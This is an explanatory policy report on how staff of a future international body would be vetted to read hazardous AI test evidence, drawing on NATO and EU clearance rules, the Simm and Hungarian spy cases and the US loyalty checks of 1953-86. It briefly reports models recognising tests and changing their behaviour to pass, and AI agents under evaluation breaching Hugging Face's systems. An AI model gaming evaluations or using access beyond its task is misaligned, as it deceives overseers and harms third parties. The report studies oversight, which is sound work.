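# National Clearance or Independent Vetting for the International Staff Who Assess Hazardous AI Evidence

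## The people who would read hazardous AI evidence, and what vetting them involves

Companies and governments test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice develop a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. If states agreed on limits to those abilities, they would need a way to check whether a system had exceeded them. Policymakers and researchers have discussed giving that job to an international body, but no such body exists. It would rely on assessors to examine the test material and reach a judgement. Some of that material would be hazardous AI evidence, which shows what an AI system can do and would help someone cause serious harm or copy the system if it leaked.

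Before assessors could see hazardous AI evidence, someone would have to vet them, which means gathering information about them and judging whether they can be trusted with sensitive material. A clearance is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified material up to a stated level. The international body could rely on clearances, with each government vouching for its own nationals, or try to vet people itself.

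*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that states might want to verify. Developers would have to run specific tests of how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. Suppose a developer runs the biological test and reports a score just under the agreed limit. An assessor from another country has to say whether the model is really under it.

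The score will not be enough for that, because a model's result depends on how hard the testers pushed it. Evaluators interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also worry that models increasingly recognize tests and change their behaviour to pass. The assessor therefore needs the complete transcripts, which record everything the testers typed and the model answered and, in a cyber test, every command the model ran.

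A biological file of this kind would hold specialists' questions about the steps where a would-be weapon maker gets stuck, along with the model's answers, perhaps given with its safeguards switched off. It would also hold the marking scheme, which may be the most dangerous part because it shows which of the model's answers are right. A cyber file could include working attack code for software flaws that nobody has yet repaired. Both might record the jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that worked. Canada's AI safety institute generally argues for transparency in testing but would still withhold weapons-related and cyber datasets and lessons about jailbreaks, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute.

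If such a file leaked, anyone could read a tested set of instructions with the mistakes already marked. The jailbreaks would work on public versions of the model until the developer blocked them. The test would also lose its value, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and a model's answers are weak evidence of its abilities if it has already seen the questions.

The evidence-holding state, whose companies or agencies produced the file, would suffer further losses from a leak. Rivals would learn how capable its best systems are and could train their own models on the transcripts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness they need to prove compliance makes them less safe. The paper regards this as the central political challenge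 for some AI agreements. Using human readers makes the trade-off worse, because the nominating state, which proposed the leaker as an assessor, might lose very little from the leak and could even have arranged it.

Engineers may eventually reduce how much evidence people have to read. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states verify together and that runs tests without exposing the model or the data. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices to remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially. Someone will still have to look at the evidence because, as Baker and colleagues also point out, a verified score does not establish whether the test addresses the danger that worried the states.

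### What a background investigation draws on

An investigation begins with the applicant's identity and a questionnaire. Investigators then compare the answers with records that the applicant did not write. For a Security Check, the British clearance for work with material marked SECRET, officials consult the applicant's personnel file, staff reports and sick-leave returns. They also check credit history, Security Service (MI5) records and criminal convictions, including old ones that the law treats as spent, according to the UK government's *National security vetting*.

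Developed Vetting goes further, with more financial checks, interviews with character referees and a detailed interview by a vetting officer. According to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting*, officers need this level for postings to sites such as AWE, where Britain builds its nuclear warheads. Vetting officers also ask about relationships and associations, because somebody close to the applicant may be able to pressure them.

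The American method is similar but relies more visibly on field inquiries. Investigators from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) may search the records of police forces, courts, employers, schools and creditors, and question friends, colleagues, landlords, relatives and neighbours. Several investigators can work on one case at the same time, depending on where the applicant has lived and worked, according to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*.

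Nearly everything on these lists depends on the power of a state. Police forces answer to a government. A credit agency releases a person's history because national law permits or obliges it to, and MI5 decides which allies see its files. An international organization has only the powers its members grant it, and no territory where it could make law. It has no police files, no jurisdiction over a bank in Texas or an employer in Shanghai, and no intelligence service that could find out whether an applicant met a foreign agent last year. It can ask governments for this information, but they may refuse or answer selectively. Otherwise it has only public information and what the applicant agrees to hand over.

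The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes and is the usual model in proposals for an AI inspectorate, faces similar limits even on its main subject. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the agency's information into three streams: reports from states, data from its own inspections and other field activities, and other material such as open sources and information that states volunteer about one another. Its inspection rights cover nuclear material and facilities, so they do not let it examine an employee's bank account. An AI body would start with less, because no central authority can yet require developers to declare even their hardware.

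NATO gets round the difficulty by leaving investigations to its members' governments. A national government can do this without much thought about who decides what, because for its own employees it takes every decision itself. Once an international body is involved, four questions come apart:

- Who gathers the information? Only governments can search police and intelligence records, so the body must either depend on a government for them or do without.
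- Who judges it? A government might pass on what it found, or only a yes or no, and the body might accept that verdict or reach its own.
- Who may object? A state can hold a right of refusal, a power to reject a named assessor, without having gathered or judged anything about that person.
- Who employs the assessor? A seconded expert is a government employee on loan for a fixed period who expects to return. Career international staff work for the body, draw their pay from it and owe their duty to it alone.

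The answers can combine in almost any way. For instance, one government might clear a career employee of the body, and a second government might still refuse that person access to its companies' files.

### Who does comparable work in late 2026

The groups that exist today are a UN scientific panel, a network of national testing institutes, and outside evaluators who work under contract to AI companies. A published draft agreement provides for a Coalition Technical Body, and the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but neither has yet produced an organization with assessors.

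The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office then reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General said in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He recommended 40 people based on expertise, geography and gender balance, with "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The General Assembly appointed them in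 February 2026.

Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. The UN General Assembly did not require criminal record checks, security clearances, or any review of finances beyond what people declare. Disclosure helps guard against bias, but a member who honestly declared every shareholding could still pass a document to an intelligence service.

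The gap does little harm in the panel's present work, which is to synthesize existing research on non-military AI. The panel's founding resolution gives it no right to unpublished test results. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that halting the incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. This finding about a particular company's systems is closer to an assessor's work than a literature review is, but the panel made it public.

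Disclosure has already been disputed, even as a check on bias. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The allegation rests on Byline Times' own investigation.

Some states also objected to the appointments. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote, which went 117 to 2 in the panel's favour, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Russia and China voted for it, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, citing "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee and that person's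 links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one nominee separately. The list also included nominees from Iran and Israel and two from the United States, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) from IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations.

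National testing institutes handle more dangerous material, and they vet more. Ten of them cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: those of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network was formed in 2024 and renamed after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members agreed in their mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, to share relevant research results "as appropriate". They are government institutes and offices, so the network has no individual members to vet, and each government chooses its own staff.

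Britain's hiring documents show how one government treats people who work close to hazardous evidence. Its AI Security Institute can recruit almost any nationality for technical work, and not every job needs vetting, according to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But every appointment to the team that tests models for chemical and biological risks depends on Developed Vetting, according to UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a general call for applicants to the team. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026), an advert for a post working on biological models, also requires a Security Check. Applicants must state on the form whether they hold British, American, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand citizenship. These are the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries, though the institute gives no reason for the question. It reserved another post, UK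 AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, for British nationals.

Residence matters as well as nationality. According to the institute's adverts, Developed Vetting usually requires around ten years' residence in Britain, although the general call accepts five of the last ten years, with at least one unbroken year. Presumably vetting officers want a long period they can check against British records. A virologist who had spent her career in Brazil and Germany would struggle to qualify however honest she was, yet an international body would want to recruit people with that sort of career.

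The same team gives its findings to AI companies, British officials and allied governments. An ally that trusts the British can accept those findings without having its own people read the transcripts. Rival states would have much less reason to do so.

AI companies also hire outside evaluators and control their access. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies they assess. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, was supposed to get five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. A voluntary standard in the field suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote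 the use of Anthropic's AI tools.

The objections to this arrangement are mostly about money. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they judge, and the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that some evaluators had told her they had to be careful to be let back in. California has enacted standards for organizations that employ evaluators and created a registry of evaluators, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. Whether anyone has checked an evaluator's background for security risks still depends on the employer and the contract.

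The field is also small, with a few dozen organizations worldwide, according to the head of one nonprofit who spoke to NPR. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR, a leading evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. An international body would have to recruit from the same pool. If it turned away everyone who had worked for an AI company or a government laboratory, it would have few people left who were able to assess the evidence.

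## Clearance by the assessor's own government

NATO shows how national clearance works in favourable conditions. Its 32 members share secrets every day, each government investigates its own nationals, and the other members accept the result. NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets binding rules for member states and NATO offices. Suppose NATO wants to hire a Dutch microbiologist to read secret reports on biological weapons at its Brussels headquarters. She has spent the past four years at a university laboratory in Canada.

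### From questionnaire to confirmation form

Her future manager first decides what level of access the job needs. For NATO RESTRICTED, the lowest marking, she would need only a briefing, a reason to see the information and a signed acknowledgement of her duties. She must hold a clearance for any of the higher markings, which are NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET.

NATO cannot grant an assessor a clearance without her government. Its Personnel Security Office manages the clearance process for civilians at headquarters, keeps the records and interviews staff whose clearance has come into question. But even the person hired to oversee that office can start work only once their own government has provided a clearance, according to NATO's advert for the job, *Officer, Personnel Security*.

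Her case therefore goes to the Dutch national security authority, the government office that investigates people and grants or withdraws their clearance. For NATO SECRET, she fills in a questionnaire. Officials then verify her identity, date of birth and place of birth, establish every nationality she holds or has held, and consider whether a foreign power could put pressure on her because of where she has lived or whom she has known. They search national security files, criminal records and comparable police records. These enquiries must cover at least the past five years, or the period since she turned eighteen if that is shorter.

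Dutch files will contain little about four of those five years. The authority has to fill that gap another way, and may ask a country where she lived or worked to run its own checks. Canada is an ally and would probably answer. If she had spent those years at a laboratory in Shanghai, the Dutch might prefer not to ask China, and would have little reason to rely on its reply.

The enquiries for COSMIC TOP SECRET normally go back ten years and cover much more of her life. Officials look into her finances for serious debts or unexplained wealth, and into her education, her employers and any military service. They interview her, especially if earlier checks have turned up something adverse, and they interview people who can give an unbiased account of her character and loyalty. If they hold these interviews, the enquiries need to go back only seven years.

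The Dutch authority then assesses its findings against 14 grounds for concern. They include espionage, links to terrorists or hostile intelligence services, lying on the questionnaire, criminal convictions, alcohol abuse, conduct that invites blackmail, and illness that impairs judgement. Most of these grounds call for a judgement about the whole person. A debt or a vulnerable spouse need not disqualify someone whose loyalty is otherwise beyond dispute. A second nationality from outside NATO does not disqualify someone either, if the authority sees no conflict of loyalty.

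NATO receives very little of this. The confirmation form gives her name, her date and place of birth, her nationality, the government that cleared her, the level, an expiry date and the contact details of the confirming office. It has a line for remarks but no section for findings. Unless the Dutch government adds something, NATO does not learn whether the decision was easy or close, whom the investigators interviewed, or whether Canada replied.

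### Renewal, suspicion and dismissal

A clearance lasts up to ten years for NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET, and up to seven for COSMIC TOP SECRET. NATO contributes more to a renewal than to the first decision, because by then the assessor has been working there. She completes a new questionnaire, and NATO checks it against its own security and personnel records and sends the result to the Dutch authorities with an account of her security record in the job. They can ask Belgium, as the host country, and any other member state where she has lived to review their files on her. Renewing a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance may also involve an interview with her and, if the case needs a closer look, with at least two people who know her.

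If a Dutch assessor's clearance renewal runs late, NATO asks her government to extend the old clearance or issue a temporary one. If national law allows neither, the office that employs her may accept the risk and let her keep reading secret files, as long as the Dutch government confirms that the renewal is still under way and NATO reviews the decision every six months.

One investigation may be relied on for ten years, so much depends on monitoring in between. Her employer is supposed to notice changes in her behaviour, control her access to computer systems and make her report changes in her private life. If NATO comes to suspect her, it must tell the Dutch authority, which decides whether she keeps her clearance. The heads of NATO's offices authorize access to files, and she must also need to know what is in them. They could stop showing her documents while the Dutch considered the case,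 but they could not cancel her clearance.

A government can act against her much more decisively. If the Dutch suspend or withdraw her clearance, they notify NATO at once, and NATO must bar her from classified material. According to a legal note co-written by Tom Van Achter, NATO must then also end her appointment, and it must do the same if her government declines to renew the clearance. The note also describes a judgment of 9 January 2014 in which NATO's Appeals Board held that a dismissal must be judged on the facts of the day it took effect, so a government's later decision to restore the clearance has no bearing on whether the dismissal was lawful. A wrongly accused employee can apply to be taken back, and can probably appeal if NATO refuses.

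The directive does not oblige a government to give NATO its reasons for withdrawing a clearance. This seldom raises suspicion among allies, since a government usually has little to gain from removing its own national from the staff. An assessor of AI systems would be more exposed. If a Dutch assessor concluded that a Dutch company's model had crossed an agreed limit, the finding would embarrass the Dutch government, which could end her career by withdrawing her clearance. The United States put similar pressure on the UN from 1953 over the loyalty of the UN's American staff.

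NATO also lets some people see secrets without clearance. Each state's law governs access for ministers, members of parliament and judges. Interpreters, including some from outside NATO, may see specific items up to COSMIC TOP SECRET if they sign an acknowledgement of their duties and the head of the office accepts a compelling written justification. An international body examining American and Chinese models would need interpreters constantly, so such an exception would soon become routine.

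### How long it takes

The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) states that a Security Check takes one month on average and Developed Vetting typically takes three to six months. The government describes these as approximate minimums and warns that vetting takes longer for applicants who have not lived in Britain long enough. Applicants living abroad normally have to return to Britain for their interview, according to UK Security Vetting's *International Personnel Security Clearances*.

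These periods are much longer than the four working days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra. An international body could not wait until a model arrived to start clearing specialists, so it would need a permanent staff or a list of experts who already held clearances.

Britain's rules would make such a list difficult to build. Officials refuse "speculative" requests to clear people for work they may never do, and will not vet anyone to a higher level than the job requires. They consider only requests covered by an existing security agreement or understanding between Britain and the organization. An international AI body would therefore have to negotiate such an agreement with Britain before its first British assessor could apply, and probably similar agreements with other governments.

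The British government also acknowledges that a clearance quickly goes out of date. It describes a clearance as an assessment of the person at the time of vetting and relies on the employer to monitor the holder afterwards. It calls this duty especially important for these holders because they do not work for Britain.

### The European Union's version

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), national authorities investigate the person, and the EU institution that employs them then authorizes access. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) requires the same kind of authorization for the Commission's own staff. Officials must consent in writing to the clearance procedure, and those who refuse cannot hold a post that involves information marked EU CONFIDENTIAL or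 above.

The authorization step gives the Commission a decision of its own, which could matter to an AI body that did not want to accept every state's nominee automatically. But it gives the Commission no more information, because the authorization still has to be based on what the national authority chooses to report. The practical difference from NATO is small, because NATO's heads of office also control who reads what.

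### What allies take for granted

Nobody at NATO repeats the Dutch investigation, so the other members need reasons to trust it. A common standard provides some of them, since every authority must make at least the same enquiries and consider the same 14 grounds. But much of the standard is subject to "national laws and regulations", and one authority may be able to examine records that are closed to another. The EU similarly expects member states and institutions to protect classified information to an "equivalent" level by their own methods.

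Members tolerate these differences because they jointly own the secrets. The reports the microbiologist reads might draw on Dutch intelligence, and a leak might endanger Dutch soldiers, so the Dutch have their own reasons to investigate her properly. A government that nominated an assessor to read a rival's test transcripts would have much less at stake, because only other states' nominees would put its own companies' files at risk.

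NATO members also broadly agree on which states threaten them. NATO's grounds for concern include association with the intelligence services of foreign states that may threaten the alliance, and support for groups that seek to overthrow a member's government by violent or other unlawful means. These clauses are easy to apply when members have the same states in mind. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would want the other's intelligence services on the list. The negotiators would have to omit the clause about intelligence services or write it so vaguely that each government could interpret it as it liked.

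NATO's treatment of outsiders shows how far its members are prepared to stretch the system. Citizens of non-NATO states sometimes serve inside a member's armed forces or ministries, and paragraph 49 of the directive allows them to see NATO secrets when a specific operation or programme requires it. The member state that employs them must satisfy several conditions:

- It must be willing to share its own secrets, of a similar kind and level, with the person's home state.
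- The person must have passed a clearance process at least as rigorous as the one for NATO nationals.
- It must have enough control and jurisdiction over the person to take legal action if he or she mishandles the information.
- The person may not see special categories of information, including ATOMAL, the marking for nuclear weapons information that the United States and Britain release to NATO.

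Under the condition on sharing, a foreign officer who does well in vetting still gets no access unless his host would be willing to share secrets of that kind with his government. NATO has apparently allowed for the possibility that his government will learn what he reads.

A Chinese assessor of American AI systems would fail this test because the United States would not share comparable secrets with China, and an American assessor in China would fail it for the same reason. Both would probably fail the test of jurisdiction too, since they would go home when the work was finished. Hazardous AI evidence also resembles the nuclear information that NATO does not share with outsiders at all.

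### The head of Estonia's security authority

National clearance can fail even when all of these conditions hold. Herman Simm rose through Estonia's police to become its director and later joined the Ministry of Defence, where he ran the national security authority. His responsibilities included clearances for military, security and intelligence personnel, according to eesti.ca, an Estonian-Canadian news site. He was also responsible for signing agreements with partner countries on protecting classified information, according to *Simm gets 12 years for treason* in The Baltic Times. When Estonia joined NATO in 2004, its new allies had to rely on the word of Simm and other officials.

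He was also working for Russian intelligence. In February 2009 an Estonian court convicted him of treason and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. The prosecution case covered the period from 1995 to his arrest in 2008. Investigators said he had passed nearly 3,000 documents to Russia, according to HeraldNet's *Estonian official convicted of treason in spy case* (2009), while The Irish Times' *Estonian spy jailed for passing information to Russia* put the figure at more than 2,000 pages. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) reported that, as head of the authority, he had full access to many NATO secrets and knew the alliance's procedures intimately. A classified NATO report later called him the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history, according to *The damage done by Simm is now said to be considerable* in Maclean's.

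Vetting did not expose him. He met his Russian handlers several times a year, always outside Estonia, and the Warsaw Institute, a Polish research organization, reports that one of them eventually led Western intelligence services to him. He had left his post as head of the authority in 2006, the year Estonia's president gave him an award, but he stayed at the ministry as an adviser and kept copying documents.

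The documents may have been only part of the damage. According to eesti.ca, the Russians also wanted Simm to identify people they could recruit. His job was well suited to this, because clearance investigators ask applicants about their debts, drinking, affairs and relatives abroad, which a foreign service looking for recruits would also want to know. Whether or not Simm used his files this way, an authority that clears hundreds of people accumulates a record of their weaknesses. A state that sends its assessors' vetting files to an international body would worry about who could read them there.

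Simm's case exposes a weakness in the confirmation form. NATO's other members received only the result of an Estonian clearance and could not inspect the work behind it. They depended on Estonia's checks, but only Estonia could change how those checks were organized. The Estonian Security Police took over vetting in the country's Defence Forces in 2009, under a law that took effect in 2008, according to the agency's own review. Simm was not arrested until September 2008, so legislators may have planned the change before they knew about him.

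An international body would not necessarily have done better. Simm would have passed a check of his criminal record and published work, and a staff without intelligence sources would not have heard about him from a Russian handler. The lesson for an AI body is that if it accepts clearances from a hundred governments based only on a form, the safety of its files depends on the least competent or most deeply penetrated authority among them.

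### Hungary and its nationals in Brussels

Simm betrayed the government that had cleared him. In October 2025, reporters alleged that Hungary's government had tried to use its own nationals inside the EU. They alleged that officers of its foreign intelligence service, the Information Office, had worked under diplomatic cover at the country's mission to the EU and had tried to recruit Hungarians employed by EU institutions. According to the German broadcaster DW, the outlets that worked on the investigation were Direkt36 in Hungary, De Tijd in Belgium, Der Standard in Austria, and Der Spiegel and Paper Trail Media in Germany.

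The most detailed claim came from an unnamed former European Commission official. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2025), he said that a man known as "V", officially a diplomat in Brussels between 2015 and 2017, had offered him money to work for Hungarian intelligence and that he had refused. The investigative outlet VSquare, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen insiders, reported that Hungarian intelligence eventually had to rebuild its positions in Brussels almost from zero. The reporters also alleged that one undercover agent was seconded to the Commission and worked on security files there, according to Newswav's *European Commission probes alleged Hungarian spy network in Brussels*. If that is right, the most useful recruit was someone the Hungarian state had itself sent, and seconded experts usually arrive already cleared.

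Hungary never gave a full answer. Its mission did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Olivér Várhelyi, who headed the mission from 2015 to 2019 and is now Hungary's European commissioner, told Commission President Ursula von der Leyen that he "had no knowledge" of the alleged activities, and repeated the denial to members of the European Parliament in January 2026. Viktor Orbán, whose government had appointed Várhelyi, lost power in the April 2026 election. His successor, Péter Magyar, who had once worked as a diplomat under Várhelyi, said the commissioner was hiding the full truth, according to LB.ua's *Витік документа ЄС підтвердив наявність угорської шпигунської мережі* (2026).

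On the day the story appeared, the Commission announced that it would set up an internal group to investigate the allegations. Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for budget and anti-fraud, led the inquiry, and in July 2026 Politico published the inquiry's findings from a document dated April. According to Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026), the inquiry confirmed the core of the allegation. Hungarian services sent several officers to the mission between 2013 and 2016, and these officers asked Hungarian officials at the Commission for detailed information about work that interested Budapest. From 2015 the officers grew less discreet, and the operation became somewhat less effective as Hungarian officials in Brussels learned of their presence. The Commission believes the operation ended in 2016, whereas the reporters had dated the network from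 2012 to 2018.

The inquiry ended there. Serafin's document attributes responsibility only to the intelligence officers, citing the "limited tools currently available to the Commission". The Commission says it is not aware of any serious security breach, but with limited tools it might not have discovered one. The European People's Party, the centre-right group to which both von der Leyen's and Magyar's parties belong, blocked a parliamentary committee of inquiry, LB.ua reported. Várhelyi kept his post, and the leak of the document renewed calls for him to resign, according to Euronews' *Commissioner Várhelyi faces criticism after spy ring confirmation* (2026).

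Hungary's case also shows that allies can come to disagree about which states are threats. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled large numbers of Russian officials whom they suspected of spying. Hungary's counter-intelligence service gave Orbán's government its own list of candidates for expulsion, but the government refused to expel them, according to the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi, cited in Babel's *Будапешт висилає російських шпигунів, які працювали в посольстві*. Magyar's government told ten members of the Russian embassy's staff to leave in September 2026. Before the change of government, there were reports that the EU was considering excluding Hungary from sensitive discussions for fear of leaks to Moscow, according to Antena 3's *Rețeaua de spionaj a lui Viktor Orban a supravegheat ani la rând*.

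A NATO SECRET clearance can last ten years, and a government's view of Russia can change twice in that time. NATO's directive covers adverse information about a person but has no procedure for a loss of confidence in a member state's judgement. An AI body with worldwide membership would face this problem much more often.

### Loyalty to the issuing government

If the official whom V approached had agreed, his Hungarian clearance would presumably have stayed valid, because Hungary would have had no complaint. NATO's grounds for concern would not have applied to him either, because they cover links with foreign services that threaten the alliance, and a Hungarian who talks to Hungarian intelligence has no such link.

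A national authority investigates whether a person will keep the state's secrets, resist foreign pressure and obey its rules. By granting a clearance, it declares that the government can rely on that person. This is useful to allies, whose interests largely match the government's, but not to rivals. If China presented an assessor with the highest Chinese clearance, American officials would learn that Beijing had investigated him thoroughly and was satisfied. They would still not know whether he would refuse if Beijing asked him what he had read, and some would regard the clearance as a reason to keep him out. Chinese officials would see an American assessor with a top secret clearance in much the same way, particularly if she had earned it at an intelligence agency.

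A more careful investigation does not solve the problem and may make it worse. If China tripled the length of its enquiries, interviewed every former colleague and rejected anyone with divided loyalties, the assessors who passed would be less likely to sell a file to a criminal but probably more willing to give it to their own government.

The argument has limits, because holding a clearance does not make a scientist an agent, and many cleared people would keep a promise of confidentiality to an international body. V's target turned him down. A government might also decide that spying was not worth the risk of losing its place in the agreement. But these reasons for confidence come from the assessor's character and the government's interests, and the clearance adds nothing to them.

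Defenders of national clearance can reply, with good reason, that only governments can search police and intelligence records and impose criminal punishment. The Commission's inquiry into Hungary shows the limits of what an institution can establish without the power to search those records. NATO makes its staff acknowledge in writing that they understand the consequences of a leak under their own national law. Estonia imprisoned Simm for more than ten years before a court agreed to release him on parole, according to the Associated Press (2019), while NATO itself withdrew the accreditation of two Russian diplomats. An international body could dismiss a leaker and perhaps sue him, but it has no criminal courts.

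The reply is convincing when an assessor acts against his own government's wishes, by selling a file or yielding to blackmail. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want a terrorist group to obtain graded answers about making a pathogen, so each has a reason to screen its assessors for debts and extremist ties, and each could place some trust in the other's screening. The reply is much less convincing for transcripts that reveal how capable a rival's best model is or that could help to train another one, because the government vouching for the assessor might be the one most likely to want them.

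Prosecution has the same gap, because a government that had asked for the file would not prosecute its own assessor for delivering it. The evidence-holding state would want to prosecute but could do so only if it had the assessor in custody, which is why NATO insists on jurisdiction before it lets an outsider read anything. Keeping the files on the evidence-holding state's territory would give its police a chance to arrest a leaker before he went home, unless the agreement had granted him immunity.

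## The United States loyalty checks on its nationals in international organizations, 1953 to 1986

NATO governments clear their own nationals to work among allies. From 1953 to 1986 the United States also checked its citizens before they worked at the United Nations and several related agencies, whose staff are not supposed to take orders from any government. Few of these people handled secrets, but in practice they could not start work until the check was complete. Courts examined the programme closely before one stopped it.

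### Why Truman issued the order

When governments negotiated the UN Charter, the United States wanted the UN to choose its staff freely, and for the first few years it neither recommended nor cleared American candidates. In the autumn of 1949, the State Department became worried that American Communists had joined the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. It secretly arranged to tell Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, which of his American employees and applicants it objected to. Its comments were very brief because the information behind them was classified. Lie also believed he had no authority to dismiss anyone for being a Communist, so he had to find some other ground in the staff regulations. This account comes from Matthews's *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1953), a secret State Department circular to 62 diplomatic posts.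 The editors who later published the circular found no documentation of the arrangement in the department's files.

The dispute became public in 1952. A federal grand jury in New York investigated Communist infiltration of the Secretariat, indicted no one, and issued a statement criticizing both the UN and the State Department. A Senate subcommittee also questioned UN employees. Twelve of the roughly 2,000 Americans working for the UN refused under oath to say whether they were or had ever been Communists, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination, according to TIME's *A Question of Loyalties*. Secretary-General Trygve Lie told nine officers who had refused to answer that they must answer or lose their jobs, and he dismissed all nine, according to TIME's *Runaway Jury*.

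Lie had asked three lawyers for advice: a former US attorney general, a Belgian professor and a British lawyer who had directed wartime censorship. They told him not to employ any American whom he had reasonable grounds to believe was engaged in espionage or subversion against the United States, or was likely to be. They also said that the US government should give him the information he needed to decide, and that all member states should recognize his independence in choosing staff. Henri Laugier, a French scientist and former senior UN official, complained in the newspaper Combat that Lie had picked the lawyers himself and had let the US government extend its investigations into the UN's own buildings (Laugier, 1953).

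President Truman signed Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office. Its preamble relies heavily on the jurists' advice (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10422*, 1953). The State Department was also trying to head off Congress. Matthews warned that if the General Assembly blocked the removal of subversive Americans, Congress would probably cut funding for the UN or make it illegal for Americans to work there without clearance. A senator had already introduced a bill with criminal penalties.

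### How the check worked

Under the original order, an American who worked for the UN, or wanted to, went through these steps:

1. The Secretary-General sent the person's name to the State Department.
2. The Civil Service Commission, which handled federal personnel matters, searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police. It also consulted schools, former employers and referees.
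3. The FBI carried out a full field investigation of everyone the UN had recruited internationally. It investigated other staff only if the earlier checks turned up something "derogatory".
4. If the FBI's report contained derogatory information, a loyalty board offered the person a hearing and then gave its opinion.
5. The State Department passed the opinion to the Secretary-General, who made the final decision.

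The head of any international organization besides the UN to which the United States belonged could also agree to the same procedure, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did so in 1953.

In June 1953, President Eisenhower replaced the regional loyalty boards with a single International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board of at least three federal officials. *Executive Order 11890* (Ford, 1975) cut back the investigations. For appointments of up to six months, the State Department normally searched only its own files. For other posts, officials searched the files of several agencies, and the FBI carried out a field investigation only if those searches turned up derogatory information.

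At any stage of an investigation, the board could have derogatory information forwarded to the Secretary-General so that he could decide whether to act before the person had a hearing. An American applicant to the UN might therefore lose a job because of an accusation before he had a chance to answer it. NATO's confirmation form errs in the other direction, since it tells the employer almost nothing.

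### Loyalty to Washington and Article 100

The board had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government. Article 100 of the UN Charter, by contrast, provides that UN staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence the staff.

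In principle, a loyal American could still refuse instructions from Washington, and UN staff regulations did not expect employees to give up their national sentiments. The executive order also left hiring and firing to the Secretary-General. But the loyalty board's list of relevant conduct did not cover whether someone would keep the UN's own information confidential or resist pressure from the American government, so a person who secretly intended to report to the State Department could have passed easily.

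Matthews gave diplomats an argument to use with worried governments. The United States would decide whether it doubted someone's loyalty, while the Secretary-General would decide whether there were reasonable grounds to suspect subversion. Because the standards differed, Washington could say that it was not dictating his decision. But Matthews also told the diplomats that the State Department hoped and expected its information would persuade the Secretary-General that the person failed his standard too.

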